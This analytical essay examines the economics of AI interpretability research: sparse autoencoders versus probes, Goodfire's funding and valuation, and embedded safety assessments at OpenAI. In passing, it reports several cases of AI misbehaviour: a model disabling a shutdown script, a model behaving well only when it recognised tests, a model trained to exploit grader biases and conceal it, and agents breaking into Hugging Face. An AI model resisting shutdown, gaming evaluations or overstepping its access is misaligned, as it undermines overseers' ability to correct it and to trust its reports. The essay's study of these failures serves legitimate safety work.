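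The team expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar messages, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar messages. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar messages. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

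Another experiment suggested one cause. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals. The probe's performance fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar messages, so the copy had lost information the probe needed.

Smith and colleagues thought the result alone was too weak to justify a change of direction, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several of the tool's apparent successes with simple methods. A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their copies of the data captured about 71% of its variation. Google DeepMind made fundamental research on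 autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had over-invested in them.

The team did find one practical use for the autoencoders, debugging its own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless messages seemed to respond to question marks. When the researchers checked the examples, they saw that only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws by simpler means.

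Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile the mixed results in *Position* by arguing that autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but good at discovering unknown ones. If they are right, a developer's product teams will have little use for autoencoders, because a production filter detects concepts its designers have already named. Autoencoders may be more useful to auditors, who have to worry about problems nobody has thought of.

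By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task connected to the safety of future systems, trying the simplest methods first, and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a concrete test. Nanda (2025), the team's leader, presented the same case to other researchers in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

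Google's interpretability team made one useful diagnosis without reverse-engineering the model or needing any of its specialised tools. In a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when a message warned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they rewrote the prompt to give the shutdown clear priority, the model complied every time.

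### Audits before release

Interpretability was more useful to Anthropic in 2025, when the company was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind's account of the new programme, the rate of misaligned behaviour (actions against the designers' intentions, such as blackmail) had unexpectedly fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, so the score was weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

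Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they steered the model by subtracting this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The 8% may be too high, because the direction could also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and removing it might have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely.

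An outside tester who could see only the model's answers couldn't have made this correction, and writing more realistic tests is difficult when a model can detect text written by another model. In return for its spending, Anthropic got a warning that its safety tests had stopped working. The warning wouldn't appear in sales figures, and its value in money is hard to estimate because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

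### Recruitment, reputation and policy

Amodei's essay is also meant to recruit researchers. It says this is an ideal time to join the field, appeals especially to neuroscientists, and mentions open positions on Anthropic's team. Goodfire's Eric Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in 2025. If he was right, even a dozen good applicants would have made the essay worth writing. The number it drew is not public.

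There is better evidence of a return through reputation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win business from big companies, because many of the steps it took to prevent catastrophes also made its models more reliable and easier to control. But Fortune credits safety work as a whole, of which interpretability is only one part, and customers who chose Claude for its reliability may not know about the interpretability research.

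Amodei asked governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic had already suggested similar transparency rules to a California task force. Amodei opposed any law that would require interpretability tests, because he thought the methods were too immature for lawmakers to know what to ask for. He also argued for limits on chip exports to China, partly because a one- or two-year American lead could leave time for interpretability to mature. Anthropic could easily comply with a disclosure rule, since it has a team and results to report, and the rule might embarrass a competitor that has neither. This shows that Anthropic used its research to argue for policies it favoured, but not that the research persuaded any government.

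### Do the teams exist because they pay?

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2024, questioned the motives behind this funding. It compares interpretability to the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so the government had a military reason to pay for what many scientists saw as exploration. The post argues that interpretability could likewise attract money because it helps developers find inefficiencies in their models and build stronger ones. Its example is Hyena, an alternative to a slow component of language models, whose designers had used interpretability benchmarks to guide their work. Idealistic researchers might then be speeding up the development of systems they fear. The writer later reaffirmed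 the main claim but acknowledged that commenters had proposed other reasons for the field's popularity.

One commenter accepted that commercial motives drive much of the safety work at AI companies, but doubted that mechanistic interpretability gets much extra funding for being a good commercial bet. He guessed that direct commercial value explains less than half of the companies' work on catastrophic risk. He thought that safety teams also reassure employees and potential recruits who care about safety, and may help a company avoid or comply with regulation. Another commenter argued that interpretability has commercial value because it teaches young researchers the skills of an ordinary machine-learning engineer, so they can move into well-paid jobs and developers can hire them for other work. The first commenter replied that this might explain why people enter the field, but he doubted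 that Google DeepMind hires them with plans to move them to other work.

The timing supports the doubters. According to Amodei, interpretability was central to Anthropic's direction from its founding, and the team was building mathematical foundations for language models in 2021. Anthropic published its production system with probes in January 2026. A company that mainly wanted cheaper filters is unlikely to have begun with five years of basic research, and the autoencoders that took up much of that effort contributed little to the eventual saving. Google DeepMind's team also denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. The team has a reason to say this, since it depends on Google for its budget, but it also publicly recommends working on the safety of future systems, which isn't what a product manager would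 ask for.

The argument for a commercial pull has become stronger since 2024. Anthropic and Google now use probes to reduce the cost of running misuse filters, and Amodei announced that he was seeking a commercial advantage. Goodfire's use of probes to reduce hallucinations is even closer to the concern raised in the post, because it makes a model more valuable to customers. But the documented savings at Anthropic and Google don't show that interpretability has helped either company build more powerful models. Misuse filters could still speed up the industry indirectly if they let a developer release a model it would otherwise have held back.

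How much of the saving to credit to interpretability is also debatable. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the autoencoder results that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody uses the direction it finds to understand the model. On this view, the $57 million in the example above is a return on machine learning in general. This is fair as a description of the science, because neither filter depends on an explanation of how the model works. But it seems too strict to exclude the saving from the return on interpretability spending, since people who study activations for a living were well placed to build the probes.

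The same discussion gives some support to the training argument. One of the Google DeepMind researchers wrote that he had done little mechanistic interpretability since the early autoencoder experiments and had moved to evaluations and other work on model internals. His skills transferred to other safety work but not, as far as he said, to making models more capable. One researcher's career isn't enough to establish what his employer intended.

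AI developers most likely built these teams out of conviction, for their reputation and in the hope of a later payoff, and saw direct savings only afterwards. Those savings now give executives a reason to favour probes over harder research, whatever their original motives.

### A budget that outsiders can't see

None of the three developers publishes what it spends on interpretability. If each of the 150 researchers in Ho's guess cost $1 million a year, including computing, a rough ceiling for the whole field would be $150 million a year, spread over every company and university that employed them. The share paid by a company of Google's size would be too small for shareholders to notice, so executives could double or halve it without having to explain the decision to anyone outside the company.

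A company's research decisions also affect outsiders who use its tools. University researchers and start-ups reuse tools such as Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind gives away, but no contract obliges the company to keep providing them. The team's 2025 change of direction was a sensible response to evidence, and it released a second, larger Gemma Scope afterwards. But a few people inside the company made the decision based on their own goals. Outside users had no say, including any biologists who relied on autoencoders to find unknown features, the one task for which autoencoders still look promising.

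## How does venture capital finance an interpretability company?

An independent interpretability company has no chatbot business to fund its research, so it needs patient investors until customers cover its costs. Goodfire has raised money by selling shares, mostly to venture capital funds. The funds charge no interest and set no date for repayment, so a company can spend years on research before it has much to sell. In return, they want the chance of a very large profit, which an interpretability business could fail to offer even if it supported its staff comfortably for decades.

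### How a venture fund earns its return

A venture fund raises money from pension funds, university endowments and other investors, who typically commit it for about ten years, and buys shares in a few dozen young companies. Its managers commonly take 2% of the fund each year as a fee and 20% of any profit. Start-ups rarely pay dividends and their shares are hard to sell, so the fund usually waits for an exit, when another company buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange.

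Most venture capital investments fail or roughly break even. A hypothetical $500 million fund might spend $100 million on fees and invest $16 million in each of 25 companies.

| Result for the fund | Number of companies | Money returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | $0 |
| The original stake | 8 | $128 million |
| Three times the stake | 3 | $144 million |
| Forty times the stake | 1 | $640 million |

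The companies return $912 million, 70% of it from one company. After the managers take their share of the profit, the investors receive about $830 million, which is only about 5% a year if the money was tied up for all ten years. Without that one company, they would lose almost half their money. A manager therefore has little interest in a company that will reliably double in value, and will accept many failures to own part of one that grows fortyfold.

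A company usually raises money by creating new shares, which dilutes the existing ones. If a founder owns half of a company and it sells new shares that make up 20% of the new total, the founder's stake falls to 40%. Venture investors also usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their investment from a sale before anyone else receives anything. Goodfire has announced rounds totalling $207 million. The terms are private, but if they are typical, a sale for $207 million would leave nothing for the founders and staff. Founders who have raised a lot of money therefore have a personal reason to try to build a company worth much more than they raised.

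The timing of an exit also matters. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised more than $100 billion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion first expected, partly because investors had become nervous about spending on AI. A much smaller company hoping to list that month would have faced the same nervous investors with less to show them.

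### Eric Ho's list

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, considered the case for venture funding before he started the company. He had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and left it in 2023 because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. His post *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, published that December, lists eleven businesses that might help make AI safer. He argued that a venture-backed company could grow faster than a charity, because donations wouldn't limit its size, and that it would attract people who might not join a charity. He also conceded that any one venture-backed company will probably fail.

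"Interpretability software" is near the end of the list. Ho imagined downloadable packages, probably open source, that would speed up mechanistic interpretability research. Large companies would pay for security, support and services. Some might also buy the software to explain their models' behavior, which regulators might eventually require. He thought it was "quite early" for this business. He was more confident about tools for monitoring language models, although start-ups with $50 million to $100 million each were already competing there. He expected most of the failures that customers wanted to catch to be mundane. Goodfire now combines the two ideas by selling a monitor that reads a model's activations.

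Ho estimated the market by analogy with finance and cybersecurity, guessing that companies would spend a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Exame reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If OpenAI's customers alone spent an extra 5% on risk and compliance, that would come to $1.75 billion in 2026 and $5.25 billion in 2027, which is enough to interest a venture fund. But the money would also have to cover lawyers, security software and tests that don't examine a model's internals, and Ho's analogy gives no way to estimate how much would be left for interpretability.

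### Three rounds and a changing product

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | What Goodfire planned to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools for inspecting, debugging and editing models |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | The Ember platform, and a larger research programme |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | A "model design environment", new training methods and basic research |

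Goodfire started in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, the legal form Ho had recommended in his post. The seed round paid for a small team and an early product. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* presents Ember as a platform that would work with any model. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures pitched it as a way for businesses to understand and control their AI systems. Goodfire also promised to do research with the developers of leading models and to give demonstrations on image generators, reasoning models and scientific models.

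Ten months later, Goodfire announced its Series B without mentioning Ember. It described an environment for designing models and for scientific discovery, which its own researchers used and which it also took to customers. It planned to put more effort into training, and wanted to work closely with a few organisations that were building advanced systems or using AI where mistakes have serious consequences. This was a considerable change from a platform that any programmer could sign up for. Silico, which followed in April, partly returned to the earlier approach, because customers pay for it by the seat.

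Venture investors own part of whatever the company becomes, so Goodfire could change its product twice without returning anyone's money, whereas a research contract usually specifies what the researchers must deliver. That freedom is valuable in a field where Google DeepMind lost confidence in sparse autoencoders about a year after making them its main tool. But to raise money again at a higher price, a company has to describe a bigger opportunity each time. "Designing the future of AI" supports a higher valuation than "adjusting features in Llama", whether or not the science has advanced that far.

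Several earlier investors, including Menlo, Lightspeed and B Capital, bought more shares in the Series B. They had presumably seen accounts that outsiders haven't, so their decision is some evidence that the business was making progress. That evidence is weakened by the fact that a higher price also raises the reported value of the shares they already owned. The new investors included Salesforce Ventures, owned by the business-software company Salesforce, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

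Anthropic's investment in the Series A drew more attention than its size warranted. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising a report by the American publication The Information, says Anthropic invested $1 million and had never before invested directly in another start-up. That was 2% of the round. If the whole round bought a fifth of Goodfire, Anthropic got 0.4% of the company, too little to give it any control. Goodfire probably gained more from the public endorsement than from the money. In a statement that Goodfire published with the news, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among its Series B investors, although its list was incomplete.

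### What a valuation of $1.25 billion requires

A valuation can refer to the company before or after the new money arrives. Goodfire announced $150 million "at a $1.25 billion valuation" without specifying which. Headline figures usually include the new money. On that reading, the investors bought

150 ÷ 1,250 = 12%

of the company. If $1.25 billion was the value beforehand, the company was worth $1.4 billion afterwards and they bought about 10.7%. The rest of this section assumes 12%.

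Suppose that these investors want ten times their money, which is $1.5 billion. If Goodfire never issues another share, the company has to be worth $12.5 billion. Young companies that spend heavily on research nearly always do issue more shares. If two later rounds sell 20% and then 15% of the company, the original 12% shrinks to

12% × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 8.2%,

and the company has to be worth about $18.4 billion for that stake to fetch $1.5 billion.

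Buyers often price a fast-growing software company as a multiple of its yearly revenue. At 20 times revenue, a value of $12.5 billion requires revenue of $625 million a year, and $18.4 billion requires about $920 million. A multiple of 20 is high for ordinary software, but investors have been paying such multiples for AI companies. OpenAI is seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is about 36 times its forecast revenue for 2026 and 12 times its forecast for 2027, based on Exame's figures. If investors paid only 8 times revenue, Goodfire would need almost $1.6 billion a year to be worth $12.5 billion, even without further dilution.

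At the prices that became public in 2026, $625 million a year is about 52,000 Silico seats or 625 research engagements at $1 million each. There are far too few interpretability researchers to fill those seats, so almost all of them would have to go to people in other jobs, such as machine-learning engineers and biologists. The 625 engagements would require far more specialists than Goodfire could hire. Revenue on this scale would more likely come from monitoring, where income grows with customers' traffic, or from a share in medical discoveries. It could also come from training methods that many developers license. All of these are possible, but none had publicly produced income anywhere near that level by early December 2026.

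Goodfire's investors can justify the investment even if they think this outcome is unlikely. If they give it a one-in-five chance and expect to lose everything otherwise, the investment returns twice their money on average. But the outcome has to be possible, so the company can't settle for being a profitable consultancy with 50 clients, even if those clients would pay for a good deal of interpretability research.

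Venture capital also runs out. If each employee costs $1 million a year, including computing, a staff of 75 would use up $150 million in two years. Payments from customers would make the money last longer, and faster hiring would use it up sooner. Before it runs out, Goodfire has to earn enough to cover its costs, raise more from investors, or find a buyer.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

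In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Goodfire.

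IT之家 reports that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement, but the two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's management reportedly thought that it might create more value in the long run by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. The price comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, nobody speaks on the record about management's reasons, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever made a formal offer. Although no one has paid that price, it is evidence that a developer took Goodfire's technology or its staff very seriously.

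We can estimate what such a sale would have meant for the shareholders if we assume that investors bought 20% of the company in the seed round, 20% in the Series A and 12% in the Series B, and ignore liquidation preferences and any other share issues.

| Shareholders | Paid in | Share of the company | Received in a $5 billion sale | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed investors | $7 million | 14.1% | $704 million | 101 |
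| Series A investors | $50 million | 17.6% | $880 million | 18 |
| Series B investors | $150 million | 12.0% | $600 million | 4 |
| Founders and staff | — | 56.3% | $2.8 billion | — |

On these terms, the sale would have made a seed investor's whole fund a success. Those who first invested in February would have quadrupled their money in less than a year, an excellent result but well short of a tenfold return. Some funds invested in more than one round, so their interests were mixed.

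Management's reported preference for independence was a gamble. Suppose that an independent Goodfire would end up worth either $12.5 billion or $0.5 billion. Turning down $5 billion then pays off on average only if the good outcome has a probability of at least

(5 − 0.5) ÷ (12.5 − 0.5) = 37.5%.

With the two later rounds assumed above, today's shareholders would own only 68% of the company by then, and the probability would have to be at least 57%. That is a demanding standard for a company that has not disclosed its revenue. Management may have seen better prospects than these, or valued independence for its own sake.

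It may also have worried that OpenAI would pay in shares. OpenAI has raised $122 billion this year, as Exame reports, so it could have found $5 billion in cash. But it was spending billions of dollars a month, and companies in that position like to pay for acquisitions in shares. In September OpenAI was looking for investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered this to $1.25 trillion and was still struggling to complete the round. At the lower valuation, $5 billion of shares at the September price would have been worth about $4.5 billion, and Goodfire's owners might have been unable to sell them until OpenAI's listing, now planned for the first half of 2027.

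According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with Goodfire and three other outside organisations to work on its models from the inside, and Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training. This gives OpenAI access to some of Goodfire's expertise without an acquisition.

### What a sale would mean for other customers

An AI developer that buys an interpretability company may want its researchers more than its products. Supporting outside customers would then compete with the new owner's own projects for the same few people. Rakuten would probably be safe for a while, because its detector runs on an open model and an engineer with the trained probes can keep them running without Goodfire. Customers of Silico or of the monitoring service on Baseten depend more on Goodfire's ongoing work. A contract might require the new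 owner to serve them until it expires, but not to renew it or improve the product.

Rival developers would have a harder problem, because interpretability requires white-box access, and Anthropic or Google could hardly let OpenAI's employees examine the activations of an unreleased model. Even if OpenAI promised to keep the teams apart, its rivals couldn't check that it did. Similarly, Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, the largest customer of the training-data company Scale AI, planned to cut ties with it after Meta agreed to buy a 49% stake. By selling to OpenAI, Goodfire would probably have lost the other developers as customers, and its management's case for independence depends on those customers.

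A large customer can insist on a contract clause that lets it leave, or keep a working copy of the software, if the supplier is sold. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to do this. If Goodfire were sold, everyone who has downloaded its openly released tools, such as its sparse autoencoders for Llama, would still have them, but nobody would be obliged to make new ones for later models.

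Scientific partners would depend on the new owner's priorities. A hospital studying genetic variants has no conflict with OpenAI and might welcome its computing power. But an owner that bought Goodfire to investigate its own misbehaving agents might see little reason to keep paying for work on Alzheimer's disease.

### What the public benefit form does

Goodfire's legal form, the public benefit corporation, gives its directors more freedom in such a decision and adds few obligations. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. A director without a conflict of interest satisfies the duty with any informed decision that a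 person of ordinary, sound judgment might approve.

The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Unless its charter or bylaws require more, it doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it. Customers and members of the public can't sue if they think the directors have neglected the benefit. Shareholders can, but if the company is private, they must together own at least 2% of its shares. On the assumptions above, Anthropic's holding would be much too small to qualify by itself.

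Public benefit corporation status does not cap profits, reserve money for research or forbid a sale. Since Delaware relaxed its rule in 2020, shareholders can usually give up the status by a simple majority vote. A buyer who acquired all the shares could therefore turn Goodfire into an ordinary company immediately.

Being a public benefit corporation matters most when directors want to do something that costs shareholders money. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell it for cash, they generally have to seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a stronger legal basis for choosing a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the company's tools available to everyone. They may also take the highest bid, provided they have weighed the alternatives. Goodfire turned down OpenAI, reportedly because independence could be worth more. Directors of any company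 could have given that reason, so Goodfire's legal form may not have affected the decision.

Ho knew that stronger arrangements existed. He wrote a few weeks after OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, and he thought the episode would make investors wary of unusual structures. He also thought an organisation that posed little catastrophic risk of its own would gain little from such a structure. That argument was reasonable for a company selling tools to inspect models, but it is less convincing for one that now wants to change how the most capable models learn, because mistakes in training could spread to everyone who uses those models.

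### Apollo Research and the smaller start-ups

Apollo Research also became a public benefit corporation, but it began in 2023 under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations for a new project and handles its legal and financial affairs. A sponsored project can accept grants and charge for its work, but it has no shares to sell to investors or offer its staff. As a public benefit corporation, Apollo can issue shares.

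Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had described the dangers of such a move in a comment on Ho's list. A company might start selling a product only to subsidise its safety research, then shift its best people to the product because its survival depended on sales. An evaluator that set out to test the most advanced models might discover that far more customers would pay for tests of ordinary ones. Each step would be easy to justify, but the company would end up with investors who had come for the product and staff who only wanted to build it. He advised founders to accept money only from people who shared their real aim. Another commenter replied that researchers could do better work without worrying about profit, but only if somebody else paid for it. Apollo now sells Watcher, its monitor for coding agents, so it is exposed to the pressures Hobbhahn described.

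Apollo also used to have an interpretability team. Several of its members, including Apollo's co-founder Lee Sharkey, moved to Goodfire in 2025. Sharkey had earlier worked at Conjecture, a London start-up that raised venture money in 2022 and published interpretability research in its first year. Conjecture gave up most of its interpretability work within about a year of starting. It turned to what it calls cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. It also tried to earn money from a transcription product, and so closely resembled Hobbhahn's example of a safety company with an unrelated product.

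Leap Labs, which Jessica Rumbelow co-founded in Britain, began with general-purpose tools for finding what a model had learned. It has since concentrated on scientific data. Its Discovery Engine trains models on a customer's measurements, then uses interpretability to extract the patterns those models found. The customer buys a possible discovery and may not care which method produced it. Goodfire's scientific work has a similar appeal, but Leap Labs can train a small model for each dataset and doesn't need access to anyone's large model.

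Guide Labs, in San Francisco, builds language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an open model designed so that users can trace its output to named concepts and to the training data. This approach avoids having to label features after training, but customers have to give up the model they already use. Guide Labs also has to compete with much richer companies on the quality of its models' answers.

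Guide Labs raised about $9 million in its seed round. If that bought 20% of the company, it was worth $45 million, and a tenfold return would require a value of $450 million before further dilution. At 20 times revenue, Guide Labs would need $22.5 million a year, compared with $625 million for Goodfire. A few dozen good customers could provide that. But its smaller round also pays for much less research, and training competitive language models is expensive, so Guide Labs may soon have to raise more money, which would increase its revenue target.

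## Can audits pay for interpretability, and who should pay the auditor?

A developer that must by law have an audit every year can't postpone it until business improves, so audit laws appeal to anyone who needs a regular income from interpretability. But the law usually requires only a report and leaves the method to the auditor, who has reason to use the cheapest evidence a regulator will accept. That evidence rarely comes from interpretability, unless the rules name it or the auditor can't answer the question by testing behaviour.

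The market would also have few customers. Suppose that ten developers each pay $5 million a year for an audit, and the auditors spend a tenth of that money on interpretability. That would fund five researchers at $1 million each a year, including computing. Even the full $50 million would be only 8% of the $625 million a year that Goodfire might need to reward its latest investors. A law that also covered businesses that use AI would create many more customers, but most of those businesses rent closed models and couldn't give an auditor the activations.

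### What the rules require

Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which should give auditors repeat business. But the audit requirement doesn't in itself oblige developers to let anyone study their models' activations. An auditor can largely establish whether a developer ran its safety tests and acted on the results by reading records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the tests. The timing is also difficult for Goodfire, because its latest funding might last only until early 2028, about when auditors would receive their first fees.

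California's 2026 laws set rules for auditors, which can make an audit report more credible and therefore more valuable to the company that buys it. But an auditor can be competent and independent without examining a model's activations. An earlier California law, SB 53 (2025), requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. A developer with good interpretability results can mention them in its disclosures and perhaps gain some public credit, but that is a weak reward for expensive research.

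Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body, which the provider hires. That body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has tried every other reasonable way of checking the system and found them insufficient. Providers of many other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves.

Under separate rules in the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If experts came to regard interpretability as part of the state of the art, the Act could require it without being amended. For now, developers can reasonably argue that no interpretability tool comes with a guarantee.

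The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor can test a control, such as a monitor or a limit on what an agent may do, without using interpretability, by trying to get around it. The accord may still have led to some interpretability work, because OpenAI says its November assessments, one of which was assigned to Goodfire, support its commitments under the accord.

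### When tests of behaviour are not enough

Interpretability auditors have the best chance of earning money from questions that behavioural tests can't settle. Goodfire's examples are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend) and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. It also suggests comparing a model's internals before and after a round of training, to find changes that nobody thought to test for. Goodfire sells such work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that behavioural tests can mislead, because the model's perfect scores partly reflected its ability to recognise tests.

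Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also gives models' awareness of tests as a reason for deeper access. Its other reasons have less to do with interpretability. A model might cause serious harm inside the company long before its release, and many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An assessor investigates these by reading logs and documents and talking to engineers, so much of the access Apollo wants is to the company rather than to the network's internals.

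In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find the hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Sparse autoencoders and reading the training data both helped, so the experiment is better evidence for giving auditors broad access than for interpretability in particular.

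### Inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire and two non-profits: METR, which measures what AI agents can do and investigates their failures, and Transluce, a laboratory that studies model behaviour. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and in September Sam Altman had promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI.

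| Assessor | Main question | Extent | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misbehaviour that existing tests missed? | One training run; a wider study of monitors is under discussion | The public, after possible redactions |
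| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of alignment? | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | The public, except for results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal during training? | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's platform | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will receive relevant code and data, and training records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also question intermediate versions of models. METR may sample versions of the model from its one training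 run, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within that scope.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* include access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to their unedited reasoning. Transluce may also read selected alignment tests, many old transcripts and OpenAI's safety documentation. It can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

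Only Goodfire's project has interpretability as its stated purpose. The other three assessors might study activations if OpenAI lets them, but they can do most of their described work by questioning models and reading reasoning, transcripts and records. The outside examiners' public reports will therefore mainly cover behaviour and procedures, while the interpretability team will report mainly to OpenAI.

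### What the assessors may publish

An honest assessor can still leave the public uninformed if the developer controls what the assessor publishes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample contract terms from 2024. They required OpenAI's written approval before publication and treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. They also limited the assessor's use of its results to non-commercial purposes. This limit could be costly for an interpretability company, which would hope to use what it learned in a product.

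The 2026 terms are more generous. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, according to the newsletter thezvi. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential.

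Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prohibits Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, which could be the most worrying ones. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company still receive any bad news, but the ban prevents outsiders from checking how the committee responds.

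OpenAI has also tried to influence what assessors in general examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Time for repairs is sensible when a report describes a security hole, because an attacker could use it, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules.

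### Who receives money

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. METR has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits.

Under a general policy dating from November 2025, OpenAI offers all outside assessors compensation as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline it, and OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. The policy doesn't show whether Apollo or Goodfire took money for the 2026 pilot.

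Apollo's six people will spend a combined two working years on the project. At $300,000 a year per researcher, their time will cost $600,000, before computing costs. A non-profit that refuses a developer's money has to raise such sums elsewhere, usually from donors.

Transluce also has an Independence and Transparency Policy for its work as an evaluator. For the OpenAI pilot, it has promised to document its working conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluations, so readers will be able to see what OpenAI provided and what it withheld. Even without a fee, Transluce still depends on OpenAI, which must approve the staff and can use that approval to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access.

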